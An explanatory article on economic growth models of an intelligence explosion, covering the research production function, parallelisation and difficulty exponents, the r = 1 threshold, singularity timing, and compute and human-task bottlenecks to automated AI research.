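# Intelligence explosion in economic growth models: parallel research labour, bottlenecks and the conditions for a singularity

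## The growth equation behind the debate

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve at an ever faster pace because each generation does the research that produces the next. Part of this process has begun, since AI companies now get most of their code from their own systems, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Once AI does most or all AI research, progress could keep accelerating, speed up and then level off, or slow down as the remaining problems get harder. To study these possibilities, AI forecasters have borrowed an equation that economists developed to explain why rich countries keep getting richer at a fairly steady pace.

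The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind.

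Good's argument doesn't account for improvements getting harder to make. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but it also faces a harder design problem, because the first machine has already made the easy improvements. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, each step takes longer than the last and the process gradually stalls. Economists call this diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that diminishing returns may prevent the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

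### From Romer's equation to Jones's

Put in words, the starting point is almost an accounting identity. Growth equals the number of researchers times what each of them contributes, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, call research productivity. In the growth model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, research productivity never changes:

(dA/dt) / A = δ·R

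Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and δ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. If a thousand researchers raise technology by 2% this year, the same thousand will raise it by 2% every year after that. Two thousand would raise it by 4% every year.

That last implication is the weak point. The number of researchers in rich countries has grown enormously, so growth should have sped up enormously too, and it has not. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pressed this objection against Romer's model and its relatives, and proposed a modified version. With software in place of technology in general, it is the equation that most of the AI literature uses:

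dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

This is the research production function. A now stands for the level of AI software, roughly how much a given amount of computing power can accomplish. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 gives Romer's equation, so the two exponents are the only corrections to it.

The parallelisation exponent λ describes how much research output grows when more people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers may less than double their output because some of them duplicate each other's work. Two laboratories pursuing the same result, for example, may both reach it and produce only one new idea between them. Economists call this "stepping on toes". At λ = 1 there is no such loss, and the further λ falls below 1, the less an extra researcher adds.

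The difficulty exponent β measures how much past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to a pond stocked with a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder, which is why economists call this effect "fishing out". AI research has already made some of its easy discoveries. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

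Earlier work also helps researchers by giving them better tools and textbooks. Jones uses a single exponent, β, for the net effect of this help and fishing out. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A as A rises, but less than in proportion. When β is above 1, each researcher adds less in absolute terms as A rises. In both cases, the percentage growth rate of A falls unless research effort keeps rising.

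*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working-paper version) estimates that research effort in the United States has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. Productivity growth fell by a little less than half over the same period, so research productivity, which is growth divided by effort, fell 41-fold. The paper measures effort as spending on research and other intellectual products (including software, music, books and films) divided by the earnings of highly educated workers, rather than by counting researchers. Research productivity has also fallen in narrower cases with better measurements. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity in seed breeding has fallen by about 5% a year.

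### What the exponents measure

Both exponents in the equation are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of progress with respect to research effort is λ. If λ is 0.5, a 1% rise in effort speeds up progress by 0.5%, and a company has to quadruple its research effort to double its rate of progress. The elasticity of progress with respect to existing software is 1 − β.

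The two combine into one number that matters more than either. Dividing the equation by A turns it into a growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ·R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles (if effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate).

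*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses work by Bloom and colleagues to estimate r at about 1/3 for the economy as a whole, which means that one doubling of technology requires three doublings of research effort, an eightfold increase. For semiconductors, it estimates r at about 5, assuming that the industry borrowed nothing from research elsewhere. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but in semiconductors they got harder slowly relative to the pace of improvement. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself settle whether AI research can lead to an intelligence explosion.

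As Trammell and Korinek also point out, r, the ratio of λ to β, is much easier to estimate from growth records than either parameter alone. Suppose one field has λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, and another has λ = 0.9 and β = 2.7. Both have an r of 1/3, and under steadily growing effort both grow at the same long-run rate. But if the research workforce grew tenfold overnight, the first field would speed up by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 8. Automating research would be a jump of this kind, so the size of λ matters as well as r, and λ is hard to estimate from a long record of smooth growth.

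### Four growth curves

The debate is about the shape of the curve that A follows over time. The shapes are easiest to tell apart by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. At 2% a year, a typical growth rate for a rich economy, doubling takes about 35 years. Chip density has grown at about 35% a year, doubling every two years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, classifies the possible growth paths with a simple equation in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, A: dA/dt = k·A^p, where k is a constant. The exponent p determines the shape of the curve. If p = 0, A grows by the same amount each year, so growth is linear. If p = 1, A grows by the same percentage each year, so growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates but eventually falls behind any exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage growth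 rate itself keeps rising, and the curve is a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve needs an extra term, negligible at first, that reduces growth to zero as A nears a ceiling.

Each curve in the table starts at A = 1 and takes one year to double for the first time. The hyperbola has p = 2, and the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Curve | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
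| Linear | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | Each doubling takes twice as long as the last |
| Exponential | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Doubling time never changes |
| Hyperbolic | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | Infinite at the end of year 2 |
| S-shaped | 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | Never | Levels off at 10 |

The hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date because its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is called a finite-time singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that growth might be hyperbolic for a period, perhaps one in which software improves by many orders of magnitude, before some limit slows it and the whole curve proves to be S-shaped. It is hard to tell from early measurements which curve growth will follow. In the table, the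 S-shaped curve's second doubling takes only a fifth longer than its first, a difference that noisy data would easily hide.

### Closing the loop

In models of national economies, research effort, R, is set outside the equation. It depends on how many people are born and how many of them become scientists, and better technology does not quickly produce more scientists. If R is fixed and β is positive, growth slows every year.

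AI changes where R comes from. An AI researcher is a program running on chips. If better software halves the computing power that one such program needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The supply of AI researchers is therefore computing power, C, times software efficiency:

R = C·A

The output of research has become an input to research. Putting C·A in place of R in the research production function gives:

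dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed human workforce, the exponent on A was 1 − β. After the substitution it is 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, this exponent exceeds 1 and the growth rate of A rises without limit. The substitution assumes that AI can do every research task and that no other input, such as computing power for experiments, holds the work back.

The idea of closing the loop predates economists' interest in AI. Ord traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making chips faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. This is the hyperbola from the table, but it takes twice as long. In the equation, Solomonoff's assumptions correspond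 to λ = 1 and β = 0, which mean that researchers don't duplicate work and ideas don't get harder to find. Good's argument depends on nearly the same assumptions.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a human researcher a working day. This implies 20 million researcher-equivalents, though the group allows a factor of ten either way. Trammell and Korinek start instead from the processing speed of the human brain, and find that all the Nvidia chips in the world in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers. The figure for one company is twice the figure for the whole world, so at least one of them must be far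 wrong. Both also assume software that does not exist yet. The first assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than current systems, and the second assumes AI as efficient as a brain. Even so, on either estimate, a leading company could run far more AI researchers than the few thousand people it employs.

Chan and colleagues caution that economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and it may not carry over to a research workforce that multiplies a thousandfold. Taken literally, the equation allows unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress instantly, but some problems have to be solved one step after another.

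The loop also covers only improvements that let more copies of an AI researcher run on the same chips. When A rises in R = C·A, the number of copies grows, but no copy becomes more capable. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to software advances that make each system more capable. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those advances, and they concede that this assumption is questionable.

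The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, all of it interchangeable. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who gives this example, reasonably finds that implausible. It is similarly doubtful that a million copies of a mediocre AI could do better research than Radford.

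The simplification could make the equation's prediction too low or too high. Ord treats the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. This is right if AI can already do every part of the research. If it cannot, the extra copies crowd onto the tasks that AI can do, humans still have to do the rest, and the equation predicts too much growth.

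## When automated research speeds itself up

When AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C, research effort is C·A. The growth rate of software, g, is then:

g = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

Only the level of software, A, changes here. Each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

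### The threshold at r = 1

Growth speeds up if the first effect is stronger, which happens when r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. Each improvement in software then raises the growth rate, even when outside inputs, such as human labour, stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. When r equals 1, the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially. When r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

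Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two months, its first two papers have doubled the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps doubling.

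Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and efficiency becomes infinite at the end of month 8. Ideas still get harder to find, but each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, while the workforce doubles. In the case that fizzles out, each doubling needs three times as many. The researchers in this example never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1, and r is about 1.7 for the explosion and 0.6 for the fizzle.

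Eth and Davidson argue that r can be estimated before AI does any research. The equation treats human and AI researchers alike, so records of how much human effort past doublings required also indicate how much AI researchers would need. Their best guess for r, after allowing for fixed hardware, is between 0.5 and 2, so an explosion may or may not follow. They also discuss two obstacles that the toy model leaves out: AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and training each new model takes months. They expect more efficient software to reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so they think these obstacles are more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

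Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore improves about 30-fold in less than a year, which Eth and Davidson very roughly compare to the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

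An r of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could nevertheless keep progress close to exponential by restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the rules when it seems too slow, much as they imposed and lifted COVID lockdowns.

The threshold for r is exactly 1 only if doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and multiply r by two other elasticities. One is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability, and the other is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in software efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of all three is above 1. Under full automation with R = C·A, the two other elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1. While humans still do part of the research, research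 effort can respond much less to better AI, and a high r is then not enough to make progress accelerate by itself.

The same group roughly estimates how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The group estimates that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. By this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the group also finds that it has been getting stronger.

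### When the singularity arrives

If r is above 1, the equation also gives a date. Write g0 for the growth rate at the start and A0 for the initial level of software. The solution is:

A(t) = A0 / (1 − (λ−β)·g0·t)^(1/(λ−β))

The expression in the outer brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time t*, when A becomes infinite:

t* = 1 / ((λ−β)·g0)

The singularity comes sooner when initial growth is faster or the gap between λ and β is wider. As the gap shrinks to zero, the date moves later without limit.

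Each time software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If 2^(β−λ) is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, equal to the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(β−λ).

In each of the following cases the first doubling takes three months.

| λ | β | r | Doubling times in months | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years | Singularity |
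|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, … | 38-fold | Infinite | After about 23 months |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 3, 3.2, 3.4, 3.7, … | 12-fold | 93-fold | Never |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, … | 23-fold | 2,100-fold | After about 45 months |

For comparison, constant exponential growth would produce a 16-fold gain in the first year. The case that slows down is only slightly behind this, and the fastest case is a little over one doubling ahead. A full year of data might therefore not be enough to tell whether growth is heading for an explosion or slowing down.

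In this equation, any self-sustaining acceleration ends in a singularity because the equation uses powers of A. Ord shows this with the alternative dA/dt = A·log(A), in which software grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Such an equation could hold if each AI researcher contributed slightly more as the total number of researchers grew, because they learned from each other's work. Ord considers this possibility narrow, since even a small effect from duplicated work or harder problems would rule it out. It is less narrow when research advances in discrete steps.

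### What the parallelisation exponent decides

In the table, the effect of lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 depends on whether β or r is held fixed. With β fixed at 0.4, the explosion becomes a slowdown. With r fixed at 1.5, the explosion still happens but takes roughly twice as long. Evidence that large groups of researchers waste most of their effort would therefore rule out an intelligence explosion if β were known separately, but growth records mainly reveal the ratio r.

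Once r is known, a lower λ implies a lower β. Suppose a field has doubled its software 1.5 times for each doubling of cumulative effort. If its researchers constantly duplicated each other's work, their useful effort grew more slowly than their numbers. The ideas must then have been easier to find than they appear from headcount alone, which would also help AI researchers.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, rely on this reasoning. In each run of their simulation, they draw r and the parallelisation penalty separately, then set β to match. They draw r because the best evidence measures it, though they acknowledge that drawing β directly might seem more natural because β is more basic. If r is estimated at 2 from that evidence, they point out, a high draw for the parallel term has to come with a high β.

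Because β = λ/r, the time to the singularity is:

t* = 1 / (λ·(1 − 1/r)·g0)

For a given r and starting speed, halving λ doubles the wait for a singularity. Below the threshold, a lower λ makes the slowdown more gradual. When r is 0.7 and λ is 1, as in Forethought's example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, each doubling takes 9% longer.

The starting speed also depends on λ, but the table doesn't show this because it gives every case the same first doubling time. A thousandfold jump in the research workforce would make progress about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only 8 times as fast if λ is 0.3. Both effects lengthen the wait for the singularity when λ is lower, so lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 with r still at 1.5 makes the wait about 16 times as long.

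For many practical purposes, this matters as much as whether an explosion occurs at all. The calculation assumes that λ stays constant while the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. This assumption is standard in growth models, but Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls it implausible.

### More copies or faster copies

The parallelisation penalty applies only to work that researchers do at the same time. It doesn't apply when a single researcher thinks twice as fast, since each step still ends before the next begins. Doubling researchers' speed therefore raises research output more than doubling their number.

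Davidson and Houlden calculate how much more. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in thinking labour. They also allow for the computing power that experiments need. Their formula for research effort combines labour, L, with computing power:

R = L^α·C^(1−α)

The exponent α is the labour weight. They set it at 0.5, which means that quadrupling the labour on a fixed supply of chips only doubles research effort. With a λ of 0.6, the two parts of the increase have these effects:

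- **Copies:** 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8 times.
- **Speed:** thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times.

Running 30 times as many AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, makes software progress about 15 times as fast. The same 900-fold increase in total research labour would make progress only 7.7 times as fast if it came entirely from extra copies, and 30 times as fast if it came entirely from extra speed. Under these assumptions, a 30-fold increase in thinking speed speeds up progress about as much as a 290-fold increase in the number of copies.

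The value of λ matters less when part of the increase comes from speed. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the combined effect from 15 to about 9. This is reassuring because Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for 0.6. However, the labour weight affects both parts, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait for chips to run an experiment.

The feedback loop also depends on whether efficiency gains are used to run more copies or faster ones. The substitution R = C·A assumes that a company uses every gain to run more copies. If it could instead run the same number of copies faster, the penalty for parallel work would disappear and, leaving aside the need for experiments, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1−β). Progress would then accelerate whenever β was below 1. The case with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.4 would explode instead of slowing down as it does in the table.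 Solomonoff's story about chips is an example, because faster chips make each AI researcher faster.

AI companies can already trade some efficiency for speed. One method, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it produces text faster. Forethought cites such methods as a reason to expect higher returns than records of training efficiency suggest, and imagines an AI system doing a month's thinking each day. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement, including faster thinking, as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. This keeps the equation simple, but a doubling of A in their model can be quite different from a doubling of efficiency.

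### One letter, three meanings

The threshold also depends on the labour weight, α. With computing power fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β), so progress accelerates only if α·r is above 1. If λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, but an α of 0.5 reduces α·r to 0.75 and growth slows instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's central values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give an r of 2.4 and, with the same α, an α·r of 1.2.

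Davidson and Houlden call that last figure "r" because their definition includes the labour weight, α. Ord uses the same letter for the exponent on A in the combined equation, 1 + λ − β. So if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, r is 1.5 when defined as λ/β, 1.2 in Ord's notation and 0.75 in Davidson and Houlden's.

Without the labour weight, λ/β and Ord's exponent pass 1 at the same point, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates. Ord's exponent is the better guide to the pace of an explosion. The two explosive cases in the table both have a λ/β of 1.5, but one takes 23 months and the other takes 45. Ord's exponent is 1.2 for the faster case and 1.1 for the slower one.

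### The condition of Aghion, Jones and Jones

An influential earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), seems to set a much stricter condition for a singularity. It examined what would happen if machines took over the production of ideas. Davidson and Houlden summarise its condition as a β below zero, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Nearly all the evidence on research productivity suggests that they get harder to find.

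If research effort stays fixed, growth can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that past discoveries make later ones easier. In the software model, the growing number of AI researchers adds λ to the exponent on A, so growth can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

The two conditions are closer than this suggests, because the equation that Aghion, Jones and Jones start from also has a growing research workforce. It consists of capital, K, meaning machines of all kinds:

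dA/dt = K·A^φ

Here φ corresponds to 1 − β, and λ is 1. To show why growth explodes, the paper replaces K with A, which gives dA/dt = A^(1+φ). If φ is above zero, this has a singularity at time 1/(φ·A0^φ), the same formula as before, because A0^φ is the initial growth rate. The extra 1 in the exponent comes from the factor of A that stands for the machines doing the research, so 1 − β corresponds to φ alone, not to 1 + φ. A φ above zero in the original equation therefore requires β to be below 1, not negative. With λ equal to 1, that is the same as an r above 1.

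The more important difference is where the extra researchers come from. In the software model, they come from running better programs on the same chips. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, better technology raises output, and the economy invests part of it in more machines. This economic loop could work even where better software alone is not enough, though factories and power stations take time to build. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the two loops and find that growth becomes explosive if together they are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

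With the economic loop included, full automation may not even be necessary. Suppose that machines do a fraction f of research tasks and a fraction h of the tasks in producing goods, and that a 1% improvement in technology raises the output of goods by s%. If machines and people can replace each other fairly easily, growth is explosive when:

(s / (1 − h)) · (f / β) > 1

The factor f/β has the same form as r, with the automated share in place of λ. If machines do half the tasks in both places and β is 0.5, a singularity follows whenever s is above 0.5. Phil Trammell found a mistake in Aghion and colleagues' proof of this result and supplied a correct one. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) has since presented another proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found. The result depends heavily on the assumption about replacing people. If every task is essential and doing more of one cannot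 make up for doing less of another, the tasks that still need humans limit growth.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also ask whether β would be the same for AI as it is for people. If ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are discovered first, an effect known as fishing out, AI faces the same problem. But part of the difficulty may come from human limits. Scientists have to spend years learning what is already known before they can add to it, and that training gets longer as knowledge accumulates. An AI system that could take in far more of this knowledge might largely avoid the burden. Its β would then be lower than the one estimated from human research, and an r based on that estimate would be too low.

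## How hard-to-replace inputs cap the speed-up

If the labour weight is constant, a company can always make up for a shortage of chips by adding AI researchers. At a weight of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers raises research effort about 32-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold, with the same hardware. Sceptics doubt this because machine learning is experimental, and past some point the extra researchers would only be waiting for experiments to finish.

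Economists express this kind of limit with the constant-elasticity production function. Here it combines thinking labour, L, and experimental compute, C, into research effort:

R = (α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to chips by σ%. A high σ therefore means that the company can easily replace one with the other. The function assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs.

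If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and either input can do the job alone. With enough labour, effort grows in proportion to labour even on fixed chips. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the function becomes R = L^α·C^(1−α), the formula that Davidson and Houlden use. It has no cap, but a 1% rise in labour raises effort by only α%, which is why the return that matters shrinks from r to α·r. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Once the labour term has vanished, effort can rise no further than:

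R = (1−α)^(1/ρ)·C

Unlimited labour therefore produces only a finite speed-up. If L and C both start at 1, so does R, and with equal weights the cap is 2^(−1/ρ), which is about 5.7 at ρ = −0.4 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. The table shows how research effort approaches these limits as labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
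|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No cap |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | No cap |

The value −0.4 comes from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that a maximum speed of six times today's is implausibly low for research by unlimited numbers of superintelligent AI systems. It puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and argues that within this range the exact value hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, the value matters sooner, since with a thousand times the labour, effort at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third of what it would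 be at ρ = 0.

All these figures are extrapolations far beyond the data. Forethought points out that economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. An explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, a range over which nobody has tested the function.

Forethought also treats the caps as limits on the pace of progress. But in the research production function they limit effort, which is then raised to the power λ. With a λ of 0.6, the maximum pace is 2.8 times the starting pace at ρ = −0.4, and 8 times at ρ = −0.2.

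### From a cap to a growth path

The constant-elasticity function describes how inputs combine into research effort at a given moment. It contains no past discoveries and no feedback, so it can't show by itself whether progress accelerates. Jones's equation describes how discoveries accumulate, but it doesn't specify what research effort, R, consists of. The constant-elasticity function supplies that R, so the two forms are compatible, although they are sometimes presented as rivals.

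When σ is 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is α·r = 1, as before. When σ is below 1, the fixed weight α gives way to labour's current share of effort, which is the percentage rise in effort from a 1% rise in labour:

share = α·L^ρ / (α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ)

This share falls towards zero as labour becomes abundant, and progress accelerates only while the share times r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's central values give an r of 2.4, so with a share of 0.5 the product starts at 1.2. If ρ is −0.2, the product drops below 1 once labour has grown 5.4-fold, when effort has about doubled and is still far below the cap of 32. Software keeps improving after that, but its growth rate declines.

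A sudden jump in labour makes an intelligence explosion harder to sustain. If automation multiplied the research workforce by a thousand overnight, labour's share of effort would immediately fall to 0.2. AI research would get a one-off boost, with effort rising about tenfold, and then slow down.

Forethought's best answer is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, so chips are not really the scarce input. If a doubling of A doubles both the supply of AI researchers and the number of experiments, effort doubles too, and the threshold is again r = 1, whatever σ is. This argument works only if small experiments remain informative. A sceptic can reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those a company can run. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule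 out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

### Two different bottlenecks

Besides the experimental compute discussed so far, human labour can also be scarce as long as AI cannot do every research task. Both shortages lead to the same formula, and papers use the letter σ for both, so they are easy to confuse.

The human bottleneck depends on how well AI's output on some tasks can make up for slow human work on others. A laboratory with plenty of chips, for example, might still have to wait for a few people to choose its research directions. This bottleneck disappears once AI can do every task. The compute bottleneck depends on how well thinking can make up for missing experiments. Full automation does not remove it, because a laboratory might still have to wait for chips. Since the two bottlenecks involve different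 kinds of substitution, an estimate of σ for one is weak evidence about the other.

To study the human bottleneck, economists divide research into a large number of tasks, all of them needed. AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and people have to do the rest. From here on, L counts only human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in the number of human researchers it is equivalent to. If tasks combine with a constant elasticity σ below 1, and AI labour is abundant enough that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, research effort is:

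R = (f^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As X grows without limit, the first term vanishes and effort approaches the human-bottleneck bound:

R = L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

If half the tasks are automated and σ is 0.61, human researchers can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. The abundance of automated work makes their work about three times as productive, so effort rises to about 6 times L. If 90% of tasks are automated, researchers can spend ten times as much time on each remaining task and their work is about 37 times as productive, which raises effort to about 370 times L.

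| σ between tasks | f = 50% | f = 90% | f = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

When the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1, the tasks that AI can't do put a ceiling on research effort, however much AI labour is added. With σ at 0.61 and a thousand AI researcher-equivalents for every human, effort is 5.8 times the human research labour, L, when half the tasks are automated, and about 210 times L when 90% are. At half automation, more AI labour would add almost nothing, because effort is already limited almost entirely by the tasks that AI can't do. At 90%, adding AI labour would still raise effort considerably.

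### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli puts this task model inside the research production function and asks when it explodes. Better software does two things in the model. It raises efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI already performs. It also raises capability, which here just means the automated share. Each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share, 1 − f, by μ%. The number of human researchers and the number of chips stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion then requires both of these:

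Efficiency returns: λ·η / β > 1

Capability returns: λ·μ / ((1−σ)·β) > 1

The efficiency returns, which are r applied to the cost of running AI researchers, are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the human-bottleneck bound doubles for the same increase in effort. The smaller of the two determines whether growth speeds up in the long run.

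If AI gets cheaper to run very quickly but learns new tasks slowly, AI labour grows rapidly on the tasks it can already do. Research effort still stays below the human-bottleneck bound, which rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Making AI even cheaper to run can't lift research effort above this bound, because the bound already assumes unlimited AI labour.

Now suppose that AI learns new tasks quickly, but the compute needed to run it falls slowly. The chips can run only so many AI researchers, and as these researchers take on more tasks, they have less time for each. Research effort can never exceed L + X, the combined human and AI workforce, however wide its range of skills. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth and argues that a fixed population of AI researchers, like a fixed population of human ones, can't sustain exponential growth.

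AI never fully automates research in this model, since f only approaches 1. An explosion is still possible because it depends on how fast the human share shrinks, not on whether it reaches zero. This makes the theory easier to test, because researchers can already observe how quickly AI is taking on longer tasks but cannot yet observe a fully automated laboratory.

Tadepalli calculates both returns from growth rates, without separate values for λ and β. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. The efficiency growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Half the weight goes to the highest, which measures the yearly fall in the computing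 needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions. This estimate is the closest to the quantity in the theory, and using it alone would raise the returns to 1.36.

The estimate of capability returns starts from the time horizon of AI systems, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures. The horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. In the model, AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the horizon determines the share of work that is automated. Given the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns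 come to 3.45.

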